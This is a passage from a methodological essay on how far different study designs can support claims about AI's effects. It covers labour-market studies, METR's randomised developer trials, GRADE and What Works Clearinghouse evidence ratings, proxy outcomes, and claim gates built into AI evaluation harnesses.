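They estimate σ at 0.25. If θ is 0.5, for example, the limit is about 1.26, a gain of 26%. The bottleneck explanation is plausible, but they fitted the model to the same shrinking gains it is meant to explain. The gains could also shrink because much of the extra code was not worth publishing.

The researchers matched each adopter with a developer from one year earlier, because many apparent non-users may use AI privately. This avoids hidden AI use but assumes that nothing else affecting the adopters changed between the two years. To test that assumption, they applied the same method to developers who adopted two coding tools without AI and found very small effects. Their estimate for autocomplete also agrees with earlier field experiments on the same tool. This agreement strengthens the autocomplete result but gives less support to the much larger estimates for agents,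 which those experiments did not test.

### Rival explanations for one employment gap

The second nurse has a counterpart in the debate over whether AI is taking jobs from young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the US payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

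This is a difference-in-differences in form, with less-exposed occupations as the comparison group, like the south branch. Reading it causally requires assuming that, without AI, young people's employment would have grown equally in more-exposed and less-exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim this, and call their findings descriptive. They report that the groups' trends already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic, and that the gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

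Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose a different cause in *The Broken Ladder*. Jobs that AI can help with can often be done from home, so AI exposure is strongly correlated with the spread of remote work after the pandemic. Remote work could hurt beginners because it is harder to teach them "from afar", as researchers at the New York Fed put it in a passage quoted by Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*.

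Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four countries. When they estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work together, the link between remote work and reduced early-career hiring remained, but the link with AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also favours an earlier cause. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

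Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond to some of these objections. They report that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work, using data that include Lambert and Schindler's own. They also find that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later decline was not simply a return to normal. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, which would not be expected if remote work were the cause. Google economists had blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

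Controlling for both AI exposure and remote work can't easily settle the dispute because the two overlap so much. Suppose 90 of 100 occupations are either high on both or low on both. Researchers can use only the other ten to tell which factor matters, and the answer may depend on how well they measure each one. If they measure AI exposure roughly, its real effect can look like an effect of remote work, and the reverse is equally possible.

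The two studies also differ in that one tracks how many young people hold jobs at a fixed set of firms, while the other tracks hiring. Temple University (2026) reports that a third study, by the economist Joshua Mask, found lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent negative effects in occupations exposed to AI. The earnings result does not contradict Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employers had adjusted hiring but not base pay.

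The payroll data support the claim that a 19% gap in young people's employment in exposed jobs had opened at these firms by June 2026. They don't establish whether AI or remote work caused it. The most informative new evidence would come from occupations that are highly exposed to AI but can't be done from home, and from those that can be done from home but have little exposure to AI.

### Randomised roll-out

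An organisation that introduces an AI tool can often assign it by lottery, whereas economists cannot do the same with occupations. A lottery between the clinic's two branches would not solve its problem, because the new nurse would still arrive at one of them. But a health service with 40 clinics could randomly choose 20 to get the model in March and give it to the other 20 in September. Until then, new nurses and other changes would, on average, affect both groups equally.

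The comparison still assumes that clinics keep to their assigned dates, that patients at waiting clinics don't get the model by another route, and that both groups record outcomes equally well. Researchers can look for violations in usage logs from the waiting clinics and in a count of missing records in each group. Because the lottery assigns clinics and not patients, the effective sample is also smaller than the number of patients. With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes at the same clinic, 4,000 patients are equivalent to about 670 independent ones, by the same correction that applies to prompts written from one template.

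The number of patients needed also depends on the outcome. If the lottery assigned patients individually, the health service would need about 1,500 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct bookings from 55% to 60%. It would need about 5,300 per group for the same chance of detecting a fall in emergency admissions from 4% to 3%. A roll-out can therefore be large enough to show that the model improves bookings but too small to show whether it improves health. In that case, the headline should be about bookings.

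METR's trials of software developers show how random assignment works in practice and how it can become harder as AI improves. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, as Dubach recounts in an essay on coding tools. The design supports a causal claim about these developers, their tasks and the tools of early 2025, but not the claim that AI slows developers down today.

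METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR considers the results an unreliable signal because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

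Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 10% and for the other half by 50%. If the developer submits only the first half, a perfectly randomized study will measure a 10% saving, which is correct for the submitted tasks but much too low for the developer's work as a whole. Holding back tasks before randomization therefore limits external validity. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Like uneven drop-out, this threatens internal validity.

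METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), shows how much selection could matter. Using assumptions chosen to favour large gains, it estimated a speed-up of 20%, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%.

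Some selection also occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The first result may therefore also have understated how much AI could help with the developers' work as a whole, though the size of the effect is unclear.

METR is changing its design, and each option it lists has a drawback. Assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. Shorter trials with higher pay could persuade more of them to accept the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the trial would measure work chosen by the researchers instead of the developers' own.

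## Setting the ceiling for a study

Each of METR's options strengthens a trial in one respect and weakens it in another, so a reviewer has to judge how the comparison arose separately from where and on whom the researchers measured the outcome. The procedure below turns both judgements into questions that a reviewer can usually answer from a study's methods section, so two reviewers working independently have a fair chance of agreeing.

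1. Write out the claim in full before looking at the results.
2. Record where the outcome comes from: a fixed set of items, people doing set tasks, or real use. Simulated users count as items.
3. Record how the comparison arose. There may be none. A comparison is observed if users, managers or circumstances decided who had the system, and randomised if a lottery decided.
4. Find the matching cell in the table and read off the strongest sentence it permits.
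5. Go through the list of faults and weaken the sentence for each one that applies.
6. Cut the original claim if it goes further than the sentence that remains.

| | No comparison | Observed comparison | Randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Items** | "The model answered 90% of these questions correctly." | "Model A's published score is higher than model B's." | "Replacing B with A raised the score on these questions." |
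| **People on set tasks** | "Volunteers with the model chose the right care in 60% of written cases." | "Volunteers who chose to use the model did better than those who did not." | "Access to the model raised right choices on written cases." |
| **Real use** | "70% of patients who consulted the model booked the right care." | "Patients who used the model booked better", or "If the groups were otherwise alike, the model improved bookings." | "Offering the model raised right bookings at this clinic." |

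The sentences in the top row don't mention patients, and those in the left-hand column don't use verbs such as "raised". Researchers can use the conditional sentence under real use for any observed comparison, provided they have a comparison group from the same period, a stated assumption, and a check that could have shown the assumption to be false. The reading scores were such a check in the study of the maths product.

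Some cases need a ruling in advance. Running two models on the same questions in the same harness counts as randomised, because only the model and chance differ between the runs. Tasks that the researchers chose count as set tasks, even when professionals do them at their own desks. If the methods section doesn't settle a question, both reviewers take the lower cell. An organisation that adopts the procedure should still have two people classify the same twenty or so studies separately and measure how often they agree, rather than assume that they will.

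### Lowering the ceiling for faults

A faulty study usually still supports some claim. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a study that lacks internal validity may still describe what happened but cannot support claims about what AI access caused. Serious faults in a trial therefore move its claim to the left in the table.

| Fault | How to recognise it | What happens to the claim |
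|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Missing outcomes exceed a limit fixed in advance | The randomised comparison counts as observed |
| Contamination | People in the comparison group used the system or a similar one | The claim concerns the offer of access, not use |
| Low power | The interval includes both no effect and an effect that would matter | "Did not detect an effect" replaces "has no effect" |
| Outcome changed afterwards | The headline outcome is not the registered one | The registered outcome becomes the headline, and the other becomes a lead for a new study |
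| One unit on a side | Only one clinic, school or team had the system, or only one lacked it | The claim describes a difference without naming its cause |

Reviewers need to choose a limit for attrition beforehand, because reasonable limits can give different results for the same trial. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government programme that reviews education research, gives the example of a trial that starts with 50 people in each group and has 40 left in one group and 45 in the other at follow-up. Overall attrition is 15%, and the two groups' attrition rates differ by 10 percentage points. That is too much attrition under the Clearinghouse's conservative limit but acceptable under its liberal one.

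Suppose 28 of the 40 people with a model chose the right care (70%), against 27 of the 45 without it (60%). If everyone missing from the model group chose wrongly and everyone missing from the other group chose rightly, the true figures are 28 of 50 (56%) and 32 of 50 (64%), and the apparent 10-point gain is actually an 8-point loss. The opposite assumption gives a 22-point gain. Neither extreme is likely, but random assignment no longer rules them out.

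Changing the outcome matters because a study with many outcomes will probably find an effect by chance. If a model has no effect on any of 12 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Repeated checking has a similar effect. Patra and Jha simulated a study with no true effect in which researchers checked the data up to 100 times and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. This produced a false effect in 37.6% of runs, compared with 2.2% for a method built for continuous monitoring. An evaluator who keeps adding benchmark runs until the new model scores higher makes the same mistake.

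The rule about single units comes from the handbook of the What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which gives its lowest rating to any study in which one side is a single teacher, school or district. The earlier comparison of the clinic's north and south branches would therefore get that rating, even with a lottery.

Five invented studies show the procedure at work.

| Study | Cell and faults | Strongest sentence |
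|---|---|---|
| A developer randomly assigns 10,000 simulated patients to two versions of a model, and version 2 does better. | Items, randomised | "Switching to version 2 raised the share of right choices that the simulator produced." |
| Researchers randomly assign 400 nurses to judge written cases with or without a model. Of 200 in each group, 66 with the model and 10 without it drop out. | Set tasks, randomised; attrition makes it observed | "Among nurses who finished, those with the model scored higher." |
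| A clinic surveys patients who used the model, and 80% reply that it helped them decide. | Real use, no comparison | "80% of those who replied believed the model had helped them decide." |
| Six hospitals buy a note-writing model and six do not. Time spent on notes had moved in parallel, then falls faster in the six that bought it. | Real use, observed, with a stated and checked assumption | "If the trends would otherwise have stayed parallel, the model cut the time spent on notes." |
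| A health service draws lots among 40 clinics. The registered outcome, emergency admissions, shows no clear difference. The press release reports better bookings, one of 12 other outcomes. | Real use, randomised; outcome changed afterwards | "The trial detected no effect on emergency admissions. The rise in right bookings needs confirmation." |

The largest of these studies supports no claim about patients. The hospital comparison supports a stronger causal claim than the nurses' trial, even though only the trial was randomised. A reviewer who checked only for randomisation would have ranked the trial higher.

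### How medicine and education set their levels

Health researchers rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that an international working group has developed since 2000. Reviewers rate all the evidence on one outcome together as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and observational evidence at low, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains. Reviewers then apply a list of adjustments to the starting level.

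The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) lists five reasons to rate evidence down: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Evidence is indirect when its patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question. Suppose four small randomised trials found that a chatbot helps volunteers judge written cases, and a guideline panel wants to know whether it helps patients. Because the trials are randomised, their evidence starts at high certainty. The panel might lower it one level because the volunteers are not patients and another because the combined confidence interval is wide. That would leave the evidence at low certainty, where evidence from observational studies starts.

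Reviewers can also raise the rating of evidence for three reasons: a large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, or remaining confounding that would, if anything, have hidden the effect. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a guide to GRADE's essentials, still starts non-randomised studies at low certainty but lets reviewers raise the rating of well-conducted ones when the pooled effect is large.

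The reasoning behind that exception can be put in numbers. The E-value of VanderWeele and Ding (2017) measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away a risk ratio RR:

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)].

A confounder tied to both use and outcome by ratios of E would be just strong enough to explain the whole gap. If one tie is weaker, the other must be stronger. In the earlier example of a useless model, 70% of users and 50% of non-users chose the right care, so the ratio is 1.4 and E is about 2.1. Reading skill was enough to produce that gap, because users were three times as likely to be easy readers and easy readers were twice as likely to choose well. For a ratio of 5, E is about 9.5, and few ordinary traits are tied that closely to both use and outcome. A very large effect makes the assumption behind an observed comparison easier to believe, but the claim still depends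 on that assumption and should be stated with an "if".

GRADE's users differ on where a study's rating should start. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, starts both randomised and non-randomised trials at high and only observational studies at low. Reviewers can then mark a non-randomised trial down for confounding, so the final ratings may end up close, but two people following different guidance could disagree without either making a mistake. Schünemann and colleagues cite evidence that trained raters are reliable, but they also expect legitimate disagreement and value the system for making the reasons visible. The GRADE working group is now replacing their handbook chapter by chapter with a new GRADE Book.

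Education reviewers went further and capped the rating each design can receive. Under the What Works Clearinghouse's 2022 handbook, a finding meets its standards without reservations, meets them with reservations, or does not meet them. A quasi-experiment, in which something other than a lottery or a cut-off score decided who got the programme, can be rated no higher than "with reservations", however well the groups are matched. A randomised trial with high attrition has the same cap. The Clearinghouse does not review before-and-after comparisons of one group, because time always differs between the two measurements. It would therefore give no rating to the doubling of pull requests at the software company.

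Randomised studies can get the top rating, and so can regression discontinuity and single-case designs. In a regression discontinuity design, a score decides who gets the programme. A clinic might offer the model only to patients with a risk score of 50 or more, then compare patients just above and just below that cut-off. The sentence from the randomised column is reasonable here if it is limited to patients near the cut-off. In a single-case design, researchers decide when a participant gets the programme and measure that person many times before and after. In all these designs, researchers or administrators control who gets the programme, or when.

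These ratings have consequences for US education grants. The U.S. Department of Education's *EDGAR and Evidence* (2018) summarises the requirements a single study must meet for each level.

| Level | Design | Clearinghouse rating | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Experimental | Without reservations | At least 350, at several sites |
| Moderate | Experimental or quasi-experimental | With or without reservations | At least 350, at several sites |
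| Promising | Any of these, or correlational with controls for selection bias | Not required | No minimum |
| Demonstrates a rationale | A logic model informed by research | Not required | No minimum |

A study can also drop to a lower level of evidence. In a handout by the American Institutes for Research (2019), a trial with high attrition drops to moderate, and a quasi-experiment without evidence that its groups started out alike drops to promising.

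Two features of the tiers would be mistakes in an evidence ceiling. The top three levels require a statistically significant positive effect, so a large, well-run trial that finds no benefit qualifies for none of them. That makes sense for a department choosing programmes to fund, but a ceiling has to be the same whatever the result. The minimum of 350 people is also a crude check of statistical power. A trial of that size would reliably detect a rise of about 15 percentage points from a starting rate near 50%, but would usually miss a rise of 5 points.

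In February 2025 Education Week reported, citing unnamed sources, that the contracts the Trump administration had cancelled included the Clearinghouse's. The Institute of Education Sciences lists one of the Clearinghouse's contracts as cancelled that month. But the four levels were still in the federal regulations in June 2026, according to the copy that CustomsMobile republishes.

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint, proposes a scale for AI that combines both axes into five levels: laboratory tests, simulations and historical data, independent audit, monitored field trial, and certification. Its checklist for a field trial includes logs, complaints and a stopping rule, which would help to catch harm, but no comparison group. A system could therefore reach the fourth level without anyone learning whether it helps. The ladder also has no obvious level for a randomised trial with volunteers.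 It is better suited to deciding how much scrutiny a system needs, which is its author's main purpose, than to deciding what a study has shown.

### When a proxy can carry a claim about the final outcome

Bookings are far easier to count than emergencies, so the health service with 40 clinics might reasonably want to cite better bookings as evidence of fewer emergencies. A proxy outcome can support such a claim if earlier research has shown that changing the proxy changes the final outcome, not just that the two are correlated.

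In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict test for a proxy. It must predict the final outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome, so that once a patient's proxy result is known, knowing which treatment they received should add nothing to the prediction. Bookings would pass if patients who book the right care fare equally well with and without the model. But if the model also reassured some patients so much that they ignored later symptoms, bookings would fail, because those patients would do worse than their bookings would predict.

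Cardiologists learned the danger of skipping this test from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. Many inferred that the drugs would save lives. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs improved the proxy, and the link between extra beats and death was real, but the drugs still more than doubled the death rate because they could also affect the heart in ways that the count of extra beats did not capture.

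Passing Prentice's test is hard. A trial large enough to show that no effect bypasses the proxy must also be large enough to measure the final outcome, which makes the proxy unnecessary for that treatment. A pass for one drug or model is also weak evidence that the proxy is valid for the next, which may work differently. Statisticians therefore often compare many trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the proxy also have larger effects on the outcome.

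Only this second approach can work for an AI benchmark. Prentice's test compares patients who have different values of the proxy, but everyone who uses a model shares that model's one exam score. Validating the exam would require a series of trials with different models, each measuring a difference in score and an effect on patients. A handful would not be enough. If eight trials showed a correlation of 0.8 between the score differences and the effects on patients, the 95% interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.96, so the exam could be a nearly useless proxy or an excellent one.

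No AI benchmark appears to have passed such a test. Merali's experiment covered 13 models but did not use their benchmark scores, and *ChatBench* used scores but covered only two models. A validation would also soon be out of date if Schmon is right that it may not carry over to new systems. Until someone runs the series of trials, a benchmark score supports at most a forecast about people that states its linking assumption.

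The same requirement applies between the lower rows of the table. Performance on written cases could stand in for patients' decisions if several trials had measured both and the effects on the two had been correlated across trials.

### Objections to ranking by design

If the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán's argument in *The C-Word* (2018) is right, a ceiling that reserves causal verbs for randomised trials would do harm. Researchers who study observational data often want to know about a cause, but journals have taught them to write "association". Hernán thinks this hides the question without changing it. Readers still draw the causal conclusion. The wording also makes the analysis harder to judge, because nobody can say which factors to adjust for without knowing what the researchers want to estimate. In the clinic's records, adjusting for reading skill is essential for estimating the model's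 effect but would be a mistake for finding out how well the model's users book.

His argument is right about the question and still allows a limit on the answer. A study of the clinic's records can state that it aims to estimate the model's effect, name the confounders it adjusted for, and report an effect that holds if no others matter. The table permits that wording. A ban on the word "effect" would forbid it and encourage vaguer writing. The conditional form has a drawback, since the "if" is the first thing people cut when they shorten the sentence, but a reader can at least see what is missing.

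By contrast, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright deny in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) that randomised trials are automatically superior. Randomisation balances the groups on average over many hypothetical repetitions, but researchers have only one trial, and its groups may differ by chance. In a trial with 100 patients per group, half of them easy readers, the share of easy readers will differ between the groups by 10 points or more about one time in six. Since easy readers choose well twice as often as the others, a 10-point difference shifts the result by 4 points even if the model has no effect.

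A randomised trial's confidence interval usually allows for chance differences between the groups, which shrink as the trial grows. Researchers can also prevent an imbalance in easy readers by randomising them separately from the rest. An interval calculated from the clinic's records doesn't allow for the effect of patients choosing for themselves. Even in a randomised trial, the interval is less reliable when a few people account for most of the effect, a case that Deaton and Cartwright stress. If a model saves money only by preventing a £200,000 hospital stay for one patient in 500, it saves an average of £400 per patient. In 82% of trials with 100 patients per group, the group without the model will include no such patient, so the model will appear to save nothing and an ordinary interval will give no sign of the missed saving. In the other 18%, the model will appear to save at least £2,000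 per patient.

Their other main argument is that applying a trial's result elsewhere requires knowing why the treatment worked and whether the same conditions hold in the new place. This is an objection to hierarchies that put randomised trials at the top for every purpose. It applies much less to a table that records realism separately and limits the trial of written cases to a claim about written cases.

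Researchers still disagree about the default. A randomised trial can be less informative than a good observational study of the same effect. The small clinic trial had an interval from −9 to +19 points. Suppose a non-randomised comparison of many clinics estimates an effect of +5 points, with an interval from 3 to 7, and its critics accept that confounding could shift the estimate by 2 points at most. The effect then lies between about 1 and 9 points, and the health service has learned more from the observational study. That conclusion depends on the 2-point limit, which researchers cannot get from the data and have to justify from knowledge of how the clinics came to adopt the model.

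The ceiling limits what a study's report can claim, and it is set separately for each claim. It does not rank studies by their overall worth, forbid causal questions or allow researchers to extend a trial's result to people and tasks the trial did not include. Researchers reporting a randomised study have to show that the random assignment was carried out properly. The requirement is heavier for an observational comparison, where researchers also have to defend an assumption about who got the system and why, and must state that assumption beside the claim.

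### Finding the step that failed

A low ceiling means an author should weaken the claim, but it doesn't show how to do better next time. Patra and Jha's framework of claims, designs and guarantees is more useful for that because it traces a failure to one of three causes. The claim may be the wrong type for the statistical method, as when an author reads a non-significant test as proof of no effect. Part of the design may break the method's guarantee, as repeated checking does. Or the guarantee may hold but not cover the claim, as when an author offers a sound 95% interval around a correlation as proof of causation.

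A study's design can be divided into five parts: how people came to receive the treatment, who took part, when the researchers looked at the data, which results they reported, and which choices of analysis they fixed in advance. The trial of 40 clinics failed in how it reported results, and fixing that requires a new trial that registers bookings as its outcome. The patient survey's percentage may be accurate for the patients who replied, but the survey has no data on how they would have decided alone, so no further analysis could turn that percentage into an estimate of an effect.

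Even a faultless randomised trial can fail to support the claim drawn from it. In Patra and Jha's example, a school district tests a reading app with 100 pupils in each group and decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost. The trial gives p = 0.034 and an interval from 0.02 to 0.58. The app probably helps, but the trial has not shown that it helps enough to justify the cost. The table would place this study in a top cell and permit the claim "raised reading scores", which a hurried reader could take as a reason to buy the app.

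Patra and Jha decline to rank statistical methods, such as p-values and Bayesian analyses, but they do treat some study designs as weaker than others. They warn that comparing schools that volunteered with schools that did not invites confounding, whatever the statistical method. The five parts of their framework leave out measurement. An exam with randomly drawn questions, a fixed plan and full reporting would satisfy all five, and a reviewer using the framework would catch a claim about patients only at the last step, on finding that the guarantee does not cover it. A reviewer who starts by recording on whom the researchers measured the outcome would catch it immediately.

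## Enforcing the ceiling in an evaluation harness

A reviewer can set the ceiling for a single study by hand, but a team that tests a new model every week makes more claims about its results than anyone will check. The harness that runs the tests already records many of the facts that determine the ceiling, so a claim gate built into it can apply the same procedure to every report. Six systems published in 2026 each do part of this, and two include experiments that test the effect of removing the gate.

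### From a declared claim to a checked sentence

Before the run, the author enters the design and the intended claim, including the attrition limit and the smallest effect that would matter. Because the ceiling depends on the design, the gate can reject a claim that is too strong at this stage, while the team can still recruit participants or change the comparison. After the run, the team can only correct such a claim by weakening it.

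Once the run ends, the harness works out the ceiling from its own records and ignores what the author called the study. It checks consent forms and session logs to see whether people took part, a dated assignment list to see how the groups were formed, and the outcome file to see what the study measured. If a developer calls a test on 10,000 simulated patients a "patient trial", the harness will find no consent forms and won't classify it as one. The harness uses these facts to place the study in the two-axis table of designs, then lowers the permitted claim if the record has faults, such as missing outcomes.

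The harness stores the ceiling in the same record as the result, so a program that copies the result into a leaderboard or slide also copies the ceiling. It then compares the population, outcome, and verb in each sentence of the draft report with the ceiling, because any of the three can exceed it.

```
before the run:
    lock the claim, design, main outcome, attrition limit and margin
    if the design cannot support the claim: warn the author

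after the run:
    row = "items"        if no people took part
          "set tasks"    if people did tasks from the researchers' list
          "real use"     if people did their own tasks
    column = "randomised" if a lottery preceded the first outcome, or
                          both systems ran the same items in this harness
             "observed"   if there is any other comparison
             "none"       if there is no comparison
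    ceiling = table[row, column], lowered for each fault in the record
    attach the ceiling to the result

for each sentence in the report:
    claim = parse(sentence)
    if the claim is unclear:               flag it for a person
    else if it is within the ceiling:      keep it
    else if a weaker sentence is useful:   substitute it, log the refusal
    else:                                  delete it, log the refusal
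```

Most of these steps compare stored values, which ordinary code does reliably. Only `parse` needs a language model or a person, because it has to work out what a sentence means.

An author can keep rewording a claim until the gate accepts it, and the log of refusals lets a reader look up the rejected versions. The log should also include old results that turn out to be weaker than they looked. Krueger and colleagues had a result in which one system led another by 0.0488 across 49,850 rows of data, with a confidence interval of zero width. They then found that every row repeated the same difference. They kept the result on record but marked it inconclusive, so that nobody later cites it as a precise finding.

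### A refused productivity claim

In this invented example, a company compares two versions of a coding assistant on 400 programming tasks and wants to announce that the new version improves productivity.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim declared before the run | "Version 2 improves developers' productivity." |
| Author's name for the study | "Productivity trial" (the gate does not use this) |
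| People enrolled | 0 |
| Comparison | Both versions attempted the same 400 tasks in the same harness |
| Outcome in the log | Whether each solution passed its tests |
| Result | Version 1 solved 280 tasks (70%) and version 2 solved 312 (78%). Only version 2 solved 52 of them, and only version 1 solved 20. |
| Ceiling | The effect of changing versions on the score for these tasks |
| Decision | **Refused.** No developers took part, and the log contains no measure of their work. |
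| Permitted sentence | "Replacing version 1 with version 2 raised the share of these 400 tasks solved by 8 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 12)." |
| Needed for the original claim | Random assignment of developers to a version for their own work, with a measure of output fixed in advance |

The permitted sentence keeps the causal verb "raised" because the design identifies an effect on the score. A gate that deleted every causal verb would have removed the one causal claim the evidence supports. The last entry is useful to a company that wants to know about productivity because it describes the study to run next.

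### Which runs count as evidence

A gate can't check a sentence against an incomplete record, so some systems check the runs first. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye et al., 2026) presents software for testing agents that browse websites and repair code. The suite admits a run as evidence only if the record identifies the task, the program that chose the actions, the software versions and the final outcome. The run must also be real, not a made-up case for checking that the suite works.

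Of the 2,114 rows in the suite's index, the gate admitted 930 and excluded 1,184. Of the excluded rows, 271 came from stress tests and lacked required labels, and the other 913 were not marked as intended for the paper. The total of 1,184 therefore doesn't measure how many bad runs the gate caught, because more than three quarters of the exclusions were for a missing mark rather than a defect the gate had found. Excluding unmarked rows is still worth doing because it keeps trial runs out of results tables.

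Zhong and colleagues also specify what each set of admitted rows may support. The 640 rows from agents built on Qwen models, for example, are evidence about speed, cost and invalid actions, but not about how capable the models are. A separate study of two ways to manage web-browsing agents shows why the record has to include the operating conditions. The first method scored 0.052 and the second 0.045 under clean conditions, but under stress they scored 0.035 and 0.045. The same reversal occurred in all 12 comparisons, so calling either method better without naming the conditions goes beyond the evidence.

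The suite tests only agents, and none of its required details would show whether a person took part. A harness that checks claims about users needs extra fields for enrolment, consent and assignment.

### What a sentence may say

RAGWarrant, software by Krueger and colleagues for AI systems that look up documents, has eight evidence classes that limit what each kind of run can support. A quick smoke test permits only the claim that the software runs. A held-out test permits a claim about one collection of documents. Monitored use in production permits a claim about that environment, but no general guarantee of safety.

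These classes rank evidence only by realism and don't record how any comparison was made. Production logs without a comparison group therefore reach the top class, although they can't show what the system caused. A harness using this scheme would need a second field to describe the comparison.

RAGWarrant is stricter about decisions. It approves a cheaper or faster version only if the version passes a set of hard gates, such as having no data leaks, and satisfies

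L(Δq) ≥ −δ, and either U(Δc) < 0 or U(Δt) < 0.

Here Δq, Δc and Δt are the changes in quality, cost and response time, L and U are the lower and upper confidence bounds, and δ is the largest acceptable loss of quality, fixed in advance. Suppose δ is 0.01 and costs have clearly fallen. If the interval for the change in quality runs from −0.008 to +0.004, the new version passes. If it runs from −0.015 to +0.011, the decision is "inconclusive", even though the midpoint is the same. An author therefore can't get a change approved by testing it on too few questions to detect a loss.

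The rule has blocked changes that looked attractive. On HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require several documents, one version cut costs and made fewer calls, but its quality score fell by 0.041, more than the allowed margin, so RAGWarrant withheld approval. A separate validator compares the wording of files intended for publication with what the evidence class permits, and looks for patterns typical of unsupported claims.

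Causal wording gets the most direct treatment from Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProCARE*, a system in which AI agents analyse health records and write up the findings. Each factual claim q needs an evidence certificate that links it to an output file, the code that produced the file, the study specification, a description of the data and any assumptions. The system then applies the rule

Admit(q) = 1 if Trace(q) = 1 and Policy(q) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

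The trace check confirms that a claim's links lead to real, validated material. The policy check confirms that the study's design permits this type of claim and its wording. A descriptive analysis can support "patients on drug A lived longer", but "drug A prolonged life" needs a causal design with stated assumptions. If a claim fails a check, the system removes it or rewrites it as a limitation.

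Fan and colleagues tested this on 36 tasks (12 research questions, each worded three ways), using liver-cancer records from one hospital. With certificates, 6% of the factual claims in the reports were unsupported. Without them, the figure was 26%, and the main problem was unsupported causal or comparative claims. The gap is large, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring relies on some of the same descriptions of the data as the gate. An error in those descriptions could affect both.

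Part of the benefit may come from making the writer list the evidence. In another comparison, 20% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims were unsupported when it received a description of the data and a template for its output, compared with 11% when it had to write out the evidence for each claim, with no gate to reject claims. The two setups may have differed in other ways, but a team without the resources to build a gate could start by requiring such a list.

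### Wording chosen before the results

Writing the possible conclusions in advance leaves less room to exaggerate later. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnvOS*, a study of whether agents notice when information changes during a task. In one set of tests, an agent had to approve insurance claims after the reimbursement limit had changed, with or without a reminder of the current policy. Before any model ran, the researchers fixed the comparisons and wrote an interpretation for each possible outcome. The software stops a run if the files no longer match the registered ones. Once the results are in, a mechanical rule selects the interpretation.

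Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in 1 of 10 cases without the reminder and 9 of 10 with it, so the registered wording allowed a claim that the reminder helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 10 to 5 of 10, but the p-value was 0.0625, just above the threshold. The wording selected for that result was that the study did not show the effect, and that this is not evidence of no effect. Claude Opus 5 was right every time in both conditions, which left no room for improvement, so the rule allowed no claim about the reminder. In a clinic-booking test of Sonnet 5, only 21 of 51 planned runs counted by the deadline, and the paper draws no inference from them.

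*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) uses a ledger of claims instead. The company behind the paper, Squoosh, uses a language model to predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test, a randomised comparison on real visitors. Every number that staff may quote has one of six labels, from "confirmed" to "refuted". The claim "about 80% accurate when confident" is labelled refuted. On a new set of tests, the model's most confident predictions were right 75.8% of the time, but always picking the new page would have been right 93.9% of the time.

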